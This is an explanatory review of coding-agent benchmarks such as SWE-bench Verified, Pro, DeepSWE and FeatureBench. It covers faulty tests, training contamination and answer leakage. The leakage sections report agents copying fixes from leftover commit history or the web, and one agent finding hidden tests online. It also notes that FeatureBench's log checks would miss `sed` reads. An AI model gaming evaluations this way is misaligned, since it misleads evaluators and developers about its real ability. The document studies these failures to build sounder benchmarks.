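| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

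If the engineers were right about these tasks, at least 16% of Verified is flawed, and the share could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, though, because the reviewed tasks were chosen by model failure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample is good for learning how grading goes wrong, but estimating a rate for the whole benchmark requires a representative sample.

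*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check all 500 tasks. Each model read the request and the tests, and judged whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. The models scored each task from 1 (the tests check what the request describes) to 4 (the tests check how the developers wrote the fix). The paper flagged a task only if both models gave it at least 3.

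The researchers checked the two judges on 206 tasks whose status was already fairly clear. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks that human auditors had called too strict, and 4% of those that annotators had cleared and nearly all leading agents had solved. Across all of Verified, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

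That difference alone doesn't show that the tests are unfair, since the judges might be picking out hard tasks. So the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests where they required something the request left open, and then regraded 2,186 patches from those submissions. Each patch had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass test. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

Looser tests also pass wrong patches, so the researchers ran a control. They used the model to loosen one test requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read some of the patches, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably incomplete fixes too.

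If every patch that passed regrading counted as a solution, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks. The researchers treat this as an upper limit. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges, so the judging was not fully independent.

### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

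An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each repository, ran tests and looked at why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

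OpenAI sorted the problems into four kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the code that the request leaves open | False rejection |
| Underspecified request | The tests check behaviour that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Misleading request | The request points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |
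| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the feature | False acceptance |

The agents and the engineers disagreed most about low coverage. This was the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task.

Datacurve had published its own audit in May, when it released DeepSWE, a competing benchmark. As VentureBeat reported, Datacurve drew 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The official tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. In one case, the developers had reorganised a private helper function, while an agent solved the task by writing the same logic inline. The agent failed because the tests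 tried to import part of the developers' version.

The two rates, 8.5% and 24%, add up to about a third, which is also the overall error rate that VentureBeat gives. They must therefore be shares of all the runs, because if one were a share of the wrong solutions and the other a share of the correct ones, the overall rate would lie between them. If the language model judged correctly, the agents' real success rate in this sample was 15.5 points higher than the measured one ($24 - 8.5$).

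This estimate is quite rough because all the runs on one task face the same tests. At the extreme, if every run on a task gets the same kind of verdict, there are effectively only 30 observations, and the 95% range around 24% is about 9% to 39%. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in finding faults in Pro, although it published its data and the agents' runs.

Academic researchers have reached similar figures. The two judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 258 of the 731 tasks, or 35%. The same paper describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, for which another group collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. The group revised 75 of those because the tests were too narrow. The judges still flagged 31% of the tasks outside those 75. The study didn't rerun any patches on Pro and had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so the judges' rate of false alarms there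 is unknown.

### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | Tasks judged | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 that five top agents all failed | The two researchers | 5–10% of the benchmark, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% of the sample, 16% of the benchmark |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Verified | All 500 | Two language models | 23% too strict |
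| OpenAI, Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | Agents and a researcher, or five engineers | 27% or 34% of the benchmark |
| Datacurve, Pro | 30 at random, 900 runs | One language model | 32.5% of runs graded wrongly |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Pro | All 731 | Two language models | 35% too strict |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. OpenAI, like Brand and Denain, started from failures on Verified, so both could miss a strict test that agents usually pass. The judges who read every task flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the leading submissions solve. Their estimate covers only tests that are too strict, while OpenAI's figure for Pro also includes tests that are too weak.

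The number of tasks judged faulty also depends on the standard used. Brand and Denain deliberately chose a strict one. They counted one task in Verified as faulty because its issue complained about negative hours but its tests also check negative minutes, though many programmers would say that anyone fixing one should have thought of the other. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the judges flag a task whenever they can describe a reasonable fix that fails the tests, even if most developers would have made the choice that the tests require.

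Reviewers who can see the project may also find fewer faults, because the nearby code sometimes supplies a detail missing from the request. OpenAI let its agents explore the repository for this reason, and they found fewer faults in Pro than the judges who saw only the request and the tests. But OpenAI's engineers could see the developers' fix and found almost as many faults as those judges, so access to more information can't fully explain the difference.

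Models can pass faulty tasks. By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best model had passed 80.3% of Pro's public tasks and failed 144. If 200 tasks were broken, that model must have passed at least 56 of them. An agent that scores 97% on Verified fails only 15 tasks, so it passes at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. Weak tests are easy to pass, and an agent can pass a strict test by guessing the required detail, following the project's habits, or remembering the original fix from its training data. We therefore can't infer much about the highest score a model can reach from the share of faulty tasks.

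### Wrong patches that pass

SymPy task 22714 in Verified shows how tests can accept an incorrect fix. With automatic simplification switched off, SymPy refused to create the point (1, 2) because its check for imaginary coordinates misfired. The developers corrected the check. An agent called CodeStory instead made SymPy skip the check in that mode. This passed the tests, but SymPy would then also accept a point whose first coordinate really is imaginary.

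Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for incorrect patches among those from three agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed, so they first ran each project's full test suite. Of the patches that had passed, 7.8% failed a test elsewhere in the project.

Their tool PatchDiff then had a language model write tests that pass on the agent's patch and fail on the oracle patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% of those certainly wrong. Altogether they estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by roughly six points.

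Behaving differently from the oracle patch is therefore weak evidence that a patch is wrong. This matters for the higher estimate by Yu and colleagues, whose strengthened SWE-ABS tests rejected about a fifth of the leading agents' passing patches. An earlier tool, UTBoost, had rejected only about 1% of the same patches. The SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average, and cut the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first to fifth.

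SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it isn't equivalent to the developers' fix. One of its examples is a Django task about passing a password to PostgreSQL. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches didn't. Those patches fail the test SWE-ABS added, which supplies a password that isn't text, such as a number. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, concerns only how Django passes the password along, so a judge from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* might well call the added test too strict.

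Yu and colleagues were aware of this risk. They read the added tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 whose tests were tied to the developers' particular solution, and rewrote or removed those tests. Dropping the 53 tasks instead would have reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (15% of the total). They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Nearly half had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete, but the researchers had no category for correct patches that the tests had wrongly rejected.

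A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from Pro, the strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out in an average score. Loosening Verified's tests would raise the median leading submission's score by up to 9 points (45 tasks), and strengthening them would lower it by about 15 points. Both figures are probably too high, and the submissions in the two studies aren't identical, so the net effect could be small. The ranking of agents is less stable, since 28 of the 30 leading submissions would change rank with looser tests and all 30 did with stronger ones.

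### What maintainers would accept

METR asked whether a maintainer would merge each patch, a standard that no test suite covers. The four maintainers who judged the original human patches also reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing which were which. The AI patches covered 95 tasks in Verified and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

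The maintainers would have merged 68% of the original human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

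Only some of these patches are false acceptances. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for turning a patch down: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or it was poorly written. A poorly written patch can still fix the bug, and if that is all the tests are meant to check, they were right to pass it. METR found that the move from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, so newer models may have fewer patches turned down for poor writing. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review.

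METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch on only one task. This is hard to reconcile with *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, where more than half of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed once the tests were loosened. With only 27 tasks, though, the true share of tasks with a valid patch could be as high as 19%. The two studies also used different standards, since maintainers may reject a patch that fixes the reported problem but isn't good enough to merge, and a loosened test may accept a patch that only half works.

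### Repairing the tests or the request

A builder who loosens an unfair test may go too far. One loosened pylint test in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* accepts any absolute path containing "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which would be wrong. Strengthening a weak test can make it reject correct solutions, as the 53 tasks in SWE-ABS show. Either way, the builder needs to try the new test on several correct and several wrong solutions, but a project's history supplies only one correct solution.

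The other option is to leave the tests alone and tell the agent what they require, as Deng and colleagues did by adding requirements and function names to SWE-bench Pro. One of its tasks is to make Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book, use Google Books when its other sources lack information about a book. The requirements name the file to change, the new function (`stage_from_google_books`) and the exact label for the new source. They also list the details to copy and require the code to log a warning and skip the book when Google returns more than one match.

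Without these additions, Claude Opus 4.1's resolved rate fell from 22.7% to 8.2%, about as steeply as GPT-5's. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, and write that a grader would ideally accept any valid one. As with the hints in SWE-Bench++, the added details make the grading fairer but leave the agent fewer design decisions.

Supplying the details doesn't remove all the unfair tests either. OpenAI's audit and the revisions in SWE-Bench Pro Verified both concern tasks that already had these lists.

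The requests in these benchmarks are also far more detailed than what people normally type. *RealSWE* studied 718 first messages that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the requests in Verified and Pro. Only 5% of the real bug-fix requests described the correct behaviour, compared with 74% of the benchmark requests.

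The researchers then rewrote 381 tasks from Verified and Pro to match these habits. One Django request became "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The code, the tests and the oracle patch stayed the same, and so did the list of function names where a Pro task had one. Seven models tried both versions three times, and all seven did worse on the realistic one:

| | Average change in resolved rate |
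|---|---|
| All 381 tasks | −6.4 points |
| 192 bug fixes | −9.1 points |
| 189 feature requests | −3.7 points |

The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the strongest available, for which the drop could be larger or smaller.

To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time for four of the models. Leaving out the description of the correct behaviour lowered the resolved rate on bug fixes by 8 points. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's set-up and other background lowered it by less than 2 points in total. Rewriting the request in a casual style, with all the information kept, made no consistent difference. For new features, the most useful extra information was the reason for wanting them, which accounted for about 3 points.

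Part of the drop on bug fixes may come from tests rejecting reasonable fixes. When a request doesn't specify what the program should do, several fixes can be reasonable, but the developers' tests may accept only one. For example, an agent told only that a date field crashes on huge years has little reason to return "0-0-0". *RealSWE* can't separate these cases from ones where the agent misunderstood the problem, because it uses the same tests for both versions of a request. It also doesn't let the agent ask questions, as a developer who received such a short message probably would.

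## Can the answer leak to the model?

The solution to every task taken from public history is on the open internet. A model may have learned it in training, which is called contamination, or an agent may find it while working on the task.

### What models pick up in training

Companies train code models on public repositories, usually in recent versions so that the models learn current practice. Most fixes stay in the code after the merge. If the training data includes any copy of Django made since the username fix, it includes the pattern ending in `\Z`, even if it doesn't include the pull request. Release notes, discussions and copies of the benchmark itself are public too.

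*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J, with The Stack v2, the largest public collection of training code, and found about 70% of the benchmarks' oracle patches in it. The leading companies don't publish their training data, so researchers have to test the models instead.

In February 2026, OpenAI tested what models already knew about SWE-bench Verified tasks. It gave GPT-5 a task's number, request, oracle patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what another model knew about the task. The models questioned were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the questioned model had revealed. Because GPT-5 had the solution and could have given hints, another judge checked the strongest cases for hints.

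All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the request for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that developers had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. Gemini's diff for the username fix had the right line numbers, but its version of the request used the merged pattern, which starts with `^`, instead of the `\A` that Grosse had proposed, so it seems to have memorized the patch better than the issue.

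A model can also recall a patch imperfectly. One Django task is to skip a database query when somebody logs in without a username. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 gave the exact patch, and its new line of code is identical to the developers'. But GPT-5.2 put the line before the code that looks for the username under another label, such as "email", while the developers put it after. Where GPT-5.2 put it, the line would lock out users of sites that pass the username that way.

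OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks showed strong contamination, and the probe doesn't measure how often a model uses such memories unprompted. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method revealed fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete oracle patch word for word. Deng and colleagues announced SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as "contamination-resistant", with code that models had not yet been trained on. The public tasks lose that advantage as companies train newer models.

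In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall Verified tasks. Experts showed a model the task's number and a little of the issue, then revealed more of the issue piece by piece, and judged whether the answers contained details the model hadn't been given. For every model tested, more than 65% of tasks showed some recall, and more than 18% showed recall of the patch or tests. The first figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it could sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named file paths correctly up to 76% of the time for benchmark tasks, and up to 53% of the time even for files from elsewhere.

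### Why memory helps with unfair tests

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django 14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the parameter's name and the suggestion that Django may have added it around version 4.1 or 4.2.

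Memory is therefore most valuable on tasks with faulty tests, where skill alone may not be enough. In the earlier example, an agent that correctly solved 80% of tasks scored 66%, because the tests rejected 20% of its correct solutions and accepted 10% of its wrong ones. If an equally skilled agent remembered enough names and details that the tests rejected only 5% of its correct solutions, it would score 78% ($0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), 12 points more.

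### How much does memory add to a score?

To estimate the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in Verified by rewording the issues, renaming files, classes and functions, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, `QuerySet`, a well-known Django class, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug was still there after these changes, and the tests that should pass at the start still passed.

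| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the most recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop and rewording the issue almost none, so the models weren't relying on the exact text of the request. But a name like `LedgerSuite` also makes code harder to understand, even for someone who has never seen Django. As a check, GPT-5.4 mini was tested on 110 tasks created after its release, and it resolved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This is some evidence that confusing names didn't cause the drop on Verified, but it is weak because 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and a proportional drop would have been four or five.

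The experiment also can't separate memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with Django, which a human Django developer would have too. None of the four models was among the strongest available, so the effect on stronger models may be different.

Wu and colleagues removed the tasks a model had probably seen. They tested whether a model had trained on a project by asking it to complete distinctive snippets from the code, then checked whether the fix was still in the project's last version before the model's training cutoff. Without the tasks that met both conditions, the best submissions on Verified in 2023 lost 42.5% of their resolved rate, and those in 2025 lost 5.2%.

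Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better, but there are other possible explanations. If a model solves nearly every task, its score has little room to drop, however much it remembers. Developers also later removed or rewrote the fixes for the remaining tasks, which may make those tasks unusual in other ways.

Comparing an agent's patch with the oracle patch is a simpler check. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test writing, found little similarity between the two among passing solutions. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but an agent can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running a model in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will come out the same each time. But a model that worked out a fix as small as the username one would also give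 nearly the same answer each time.

According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic checked its Opus 4.7 release results on the Verified, Pro and multilingual versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores.

### Answers left in the environment

An agent that hasn't memorized the solution may still find it while it works. If the builders restore a project's files to the base commit but leave the later commits in the container, the agent can read the fix in those commits. This happened in SWE-bench and again in SWE-bench Pro. If the container also has internet access, the agent can find the merged pull request online.

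Several groups have looked for this in agents' runs on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. Datacurve counted attempts to get the fix from the history, both in its own trials and in runs on Pro. VentureBeat's article on Datacurve's findings, *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, adds a figure for cheating. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a revised version of the benchmark, reports how often Claude Opus 5 went online when it could.

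| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | 57% | All Opus 4.8 runs in which the agent found the fix on the public web |
| Jain | 9% | All Opus 4.8 runs in which it took the fix from the project's history |
| Jain | 63% | Successful Opus 4.8 runs that retrieved the fix |
| Datacurve | 25% and 18% | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 runs that tried to use the history, whether or not it worked |
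| VentureBeat | Over 12% | Reviewed runs of two Claude Opus models that Datacurve flagged as cheating |
| Dan and colleagues | 5% | Opus 5 runs that contacted a code-hosting site |

Datacurve saw a rate of about 1% for Google's Gemini models and no cases for OpenAI's GPT models. Jain notes that the rate also depends on the prompt, and that agents tried more often when told to work without stopping.

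The share of runs that retrieved a fix overstates the effect on scores, because an agent may look up an answer it could have worked out. When Cursor removed the later history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on Pro. It lost about 103 tasks but had retrieved the fix on about 400 of the tasks it originally solved. If all the lost tasks were among those 400, it could still solve about three-quarters of them without retrieving the fix. Dan and colleagues found something similar for a frontier model that copied solutions from the web on 351 solved tasks. With that source blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%).

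Closing the environment didn't in itself make the tasks much harder, since Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Models can also learn this behaviour in training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, because the task images still contained later commit history.

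In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions from the commit history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points when DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro, and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The current version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, includes neither benchmark.

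### Closing the environment

The obvious defence is to remove the later history and cut off the network. Epoch AI does both for SWE-bench Verified. For each RoadmapBench task, Xu and colleagues removed the branches and version tags later than its starting release and blocked access to the original project. Datacurve trimmed the history in DeepSWE v1.1, and SWE-bench has since cleaned its own images.

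It's hard to be sure that no trace of the answer remains. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a FeatureBench run in which the model recovered the solution from another copy of the code in the container. Jain describes another case, in which the container for a task on jq, a data-processing tool, had a newer copy of jq installed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, warns that stronger models may find ways around its own safeguards.

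Dan and colleagues let the agent's container connect only to the model, and grade each patch in a fresh container so that changes the agent made outside its patch don't count. Opus 5 still resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks. Many of the tasks had also been repaired, so this score can't be compared directly with scores on the first version. Dan and colleagues point out that their safeguards stop an agent from retrieving a fix during the test, but that all the fixes are older than the models and could have been in the models' training data.

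A closed environment is also less realistic, because programmers often look things up and an agent without network access can't read a library's documentation online.

### Recent, disguised and private tasks

Disguising a project, as Chen and colleagues did, makes it harder for a model to connect a task with something it has read. Hiding the version number would also help, since GPT-5.2 used Django's version to work out whether `edit_only` existed yet. But the disguise makes runs more expensive. DeepSeek V4 Flash read about 3.5 times as much text on the disguised projects.

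Tasks created after a model was trained avoid the problem more directly. Zhang and colleagues planned monthly updates to SWE-bench-Live for this reason. For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collect new tasks continuously and mark a result if any of its issues are older than the model's release. They run every model themselves five times in the same scaffold.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
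|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The lower scores on new tasks may have a cause other than contamination. Engineers screened Verified by hand, but an automatic pipeline chose the SWE-rebench tasks, and some of those may be vague or unsolvable. The two DeepSeek versions make a better comparison because they were tested on the same tasks. The newer version scored 4.5 points higher than the older one on Verified but no higher on the March–April tasks, which suggests that part of its improvement was specific to Verified. However, it scored 2.6 points higher on SWE-rebench's January tasks.

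New tasks do not stay newer than models' training data. The first set of SWE-bench-Live tasks ends in April 2025, so those tasks probably now predate the training cutoff of every leading model. Each new batch is also small. With 110 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of nearly five points, and scores from different months come from different tasks. Using new tasks also doesn't stop an agent from looking up a fix, which is public as soon as developers merge it.

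Private code avoids both routes as long as it stays private. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain) describes CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions with its tool. Agents can use the network normally there because the solutions aren't online. But Cursor also sells a model that it scores on this benchmark, and outsiders can't check the tasks.

### Publishing the oracle patch or hiding it

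People found most of the faults described in the previous section because the tests and oracle patches were public. Kim could check DeepSWE only because Datacurve publishes its reference solutions. A secret benchmark probably has similar faults, and only its builders can find them. But published solutions can end up in training data, and agents can find them online. In one of Jain's cases, an agent found an online copy of SWE-bench with the hidden tests and oracle patches.

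OpenAI recommends putting benchmark files behind a password and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that let companies recognise the files and leave them out of training. Both depend on other people's cooperation, and neither covers the original fix, such as the username fix in Django's repository, which has no canary string. With a public project, a builder can hide only which changes they picked and what they added, such as rewritten requests.

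One compromise is to publish some tasks and hold back others. Besides its public tasks, SWE-bench Pro has a held-out set and a set drawn from private companies' code. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on held-out tasks of the same kind, contamination would be a likely reason. Outsiders can't inspect the hidden tasks, though, so they have to trust that those are as sound as the public ones.

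Builders can also publish their method, so that others can make new tasks when the old ones are no longer useful. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fixes to cryptographic software, gives this as the practical value of releasing its method. The new tasks still need checking, which is slow. For SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues paid 23 engineers for 404 hours of review.

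## Are tasks written for the purpose better than tasks taken from history?

When a benchmark is taken from public history, models may have seen the fixes, and the developers wrote the tests for other purposes. OpenAI ended its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro by asking for benchmarks "built by experienced software developers specifically to test model capabilities". It argued that issues and pull requests grow out of long exchanges between people, so the request, the code and the tests often don't fit together as a clean task.

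Instead of taking tasks from history, builders can hire engineers to write them, or delete working code and ask an agent to restore it. A company can also use its own unpublished work. All three approaches still use real repositories.

### Asking for deleted code back

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, built 200 tasks from 24 Python projects by deleting features. A person writes the installation commands for each project, which takes about three minutes, and a program does the rest:

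1. Run the project's test files and pick one that passes. Its tests become the fail-to-pass tests, and up to five other files supply the pass-to-pass tests.
2. Record which functions each test file calls while it runs, and which functions those call in turn.
3. Have a language model decide which of the chosen file's imports are the feature under test and which are only helpers.
4. Start from the feature's functions and follow the calls. Delete every function that the pass-to-pass tests never reach, up to a limit of 3,000 to 5,000 lines.
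5. Check that the pass-to-pass tests still pass, that the feature's tests now fail, and that restoring the code makes everything pass again.

This produced 3,825 environments. Zhou and colleagues kept tasks with more than 100 deleted lines, at least 10 fail-to-pass tests, and a test file from after May 2022. The installation commands took less than an hour of human work in total, while the mined Multi-SWE-bench took 68 annotators about a year. The method also recovers features that developers built over several pull requests, which mining pull requests one at a time would miss.

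This is also why the reference patches consist almost entirely of additions. The agent starts from the project without the feature, and the reference patch puts the feature back. If the program deletes a 30-line function, the patch that restores it adds 30 lines and removes none, for a novelty of 1. If the program leaves a stub with the function's first line and one placeholder, the patch adds 29 lines and removes one, for a novelty of 0.97. Shayanfar and colleagues report that most FeatureBench tasks keep such stubs, though Zhou and colleagues describe removing the definitions as well. Either way, the request gives the agent the functions' names, inputs and import paths.

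A developer who adds a feature to a live project usually has to rework existing code. In FeatureBench the surrounding code already fits the feature, because developers wrote it with the feature in place. The method also can't produce a task like the Django username fix. If the username check were deleted, an agent would have to write a new one, but wouldn't have to work out why the original accepts "joe" followed by a line break.

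FeatureBench's tasks were hard for the models of late 2025, with GPT-5.1-Codex resolving 12.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 resolving 11.0%. Unfamiliar projects can't explain the low scores, because Opus 4.5 resolved 5.2% of the tasks from the eight projects that FeatureBench shares with SWE-bench, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

It is less clear whether the grading is fair. The requests average 4,818 words because Zhou and colleagues try to specify everything the tests rely on. But on a random 30 of the tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate rose from 20% to 63.3% when it could read the tests, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 10% to 60%. The tests may contain details that the request leaves out, or agents may do much better when they can check their own work, and the experiment doesn't show which. Zhou and colleagues also removed the function signatures from the requests and concluded that agents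 need them, but without them GPT-5.1-Codex solved one fewer task out of 30 and Gemini two fewer.

Leakage is the biggest weakness. The deleted code is in every public copy of the project, so a model trained on the project has been trained on the answer. An agent can also install the published package and open its files. Zhou and colleagues left the network open, told agents not to do this, and searched the logs for signs of it, such as `cat` commands on files in Python's library folder. The patterns they list would miss an agent that read the same files with `sed`.

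### DeepSWE

Datacurve commissioned all 113 tasks in DeepSWE. Engineers compete on its platform to write challenging tasks, and many maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they write about. Nobody merges their solutions into those projects, so there is no public pull request to find. The tasks cover 91 projects in five languages.

The requests are short for the amount of work they require. They average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-bench Pro, while the reference solutions average 668 lines. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark, reports medians of 273 words per request and 38 hidden tests per task.

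Authors write the tests from the request, which is the main difference from a mined benchmark. Datacurve illustrates this with the function `runHook`, which has to run both synchronous and asynchronous callbacks. The test calls it with each kind and checks that the callback has finished, regardless of how the agent organised the code.

Datacurve says that its own review, by human experts and a language model, found fewer false rejections and false acceptances in its benchmark than in SWE-bench Pro. In its technical report, Datacurve more accurately calls the result a rate of disagreement between the tests and the judge, since the judge can also be wrong. Datacurve sells training data for coding models, so it benefits if existing benchmarks look broken and a new one shows that models have a lot left to learn. An outside audit of the graders would therefore be useful, but so far outsiders have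 checked only whether the reference solutions pass.

The first version appeared in May 2026. Datacurve compared it with the June revision, using the same settings for each model:

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 37% |

Most scores moved by less than four points. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine points on the same tasks, while Datacurve gives a run-to-run margin of about two. Changes to the environment and the grading set-up probably account for some of that gain.

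The spread between models didn't last. By early October, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each from a different company, scored between 71.4% and 72.3%, according to Vrdoljak and colleagues. LLMReference's score tracker, *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026), lists a higher score of 79.0%, which Meta reported for its own model, Muse Wonder Full.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

Vrdoljak and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't distinguish between four models this close together. They built ExpertCrowd-SWE, released in November 2026, partly to fix this. They work for Toptal, which hires out freelance engineers, and the task authors come from its network.

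Thirty-nine engineers contributed, and the final 100 tasks come from 17 of them. Authors could build a task only after a reviewer approved a short draft of it. The rules forbid tasks based on bugs already fixed in public, but authors can start from an unsolved open issue or a change they wish somebody had made. The tasks cover 87 projects in 11 languages, and 82 of the tasks start from commits made in August or September 2026. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

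The grading gives partial credit, with two exceptions for changes that a maintainer would refuse. Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$ and $c_i$ the score on it, from 0 to 1. The score for a run is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gate is a condition such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. A blocker is a criterion the change must meet, and $\kappa$ is the most a run can score if it fails one. With $\kappa = 0.60$, a run that earns 0.85 on the criteria but fails a blocker scores 0.60. Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of the 3,495 runs, and gates reduced another 2.3% to zero.

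| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
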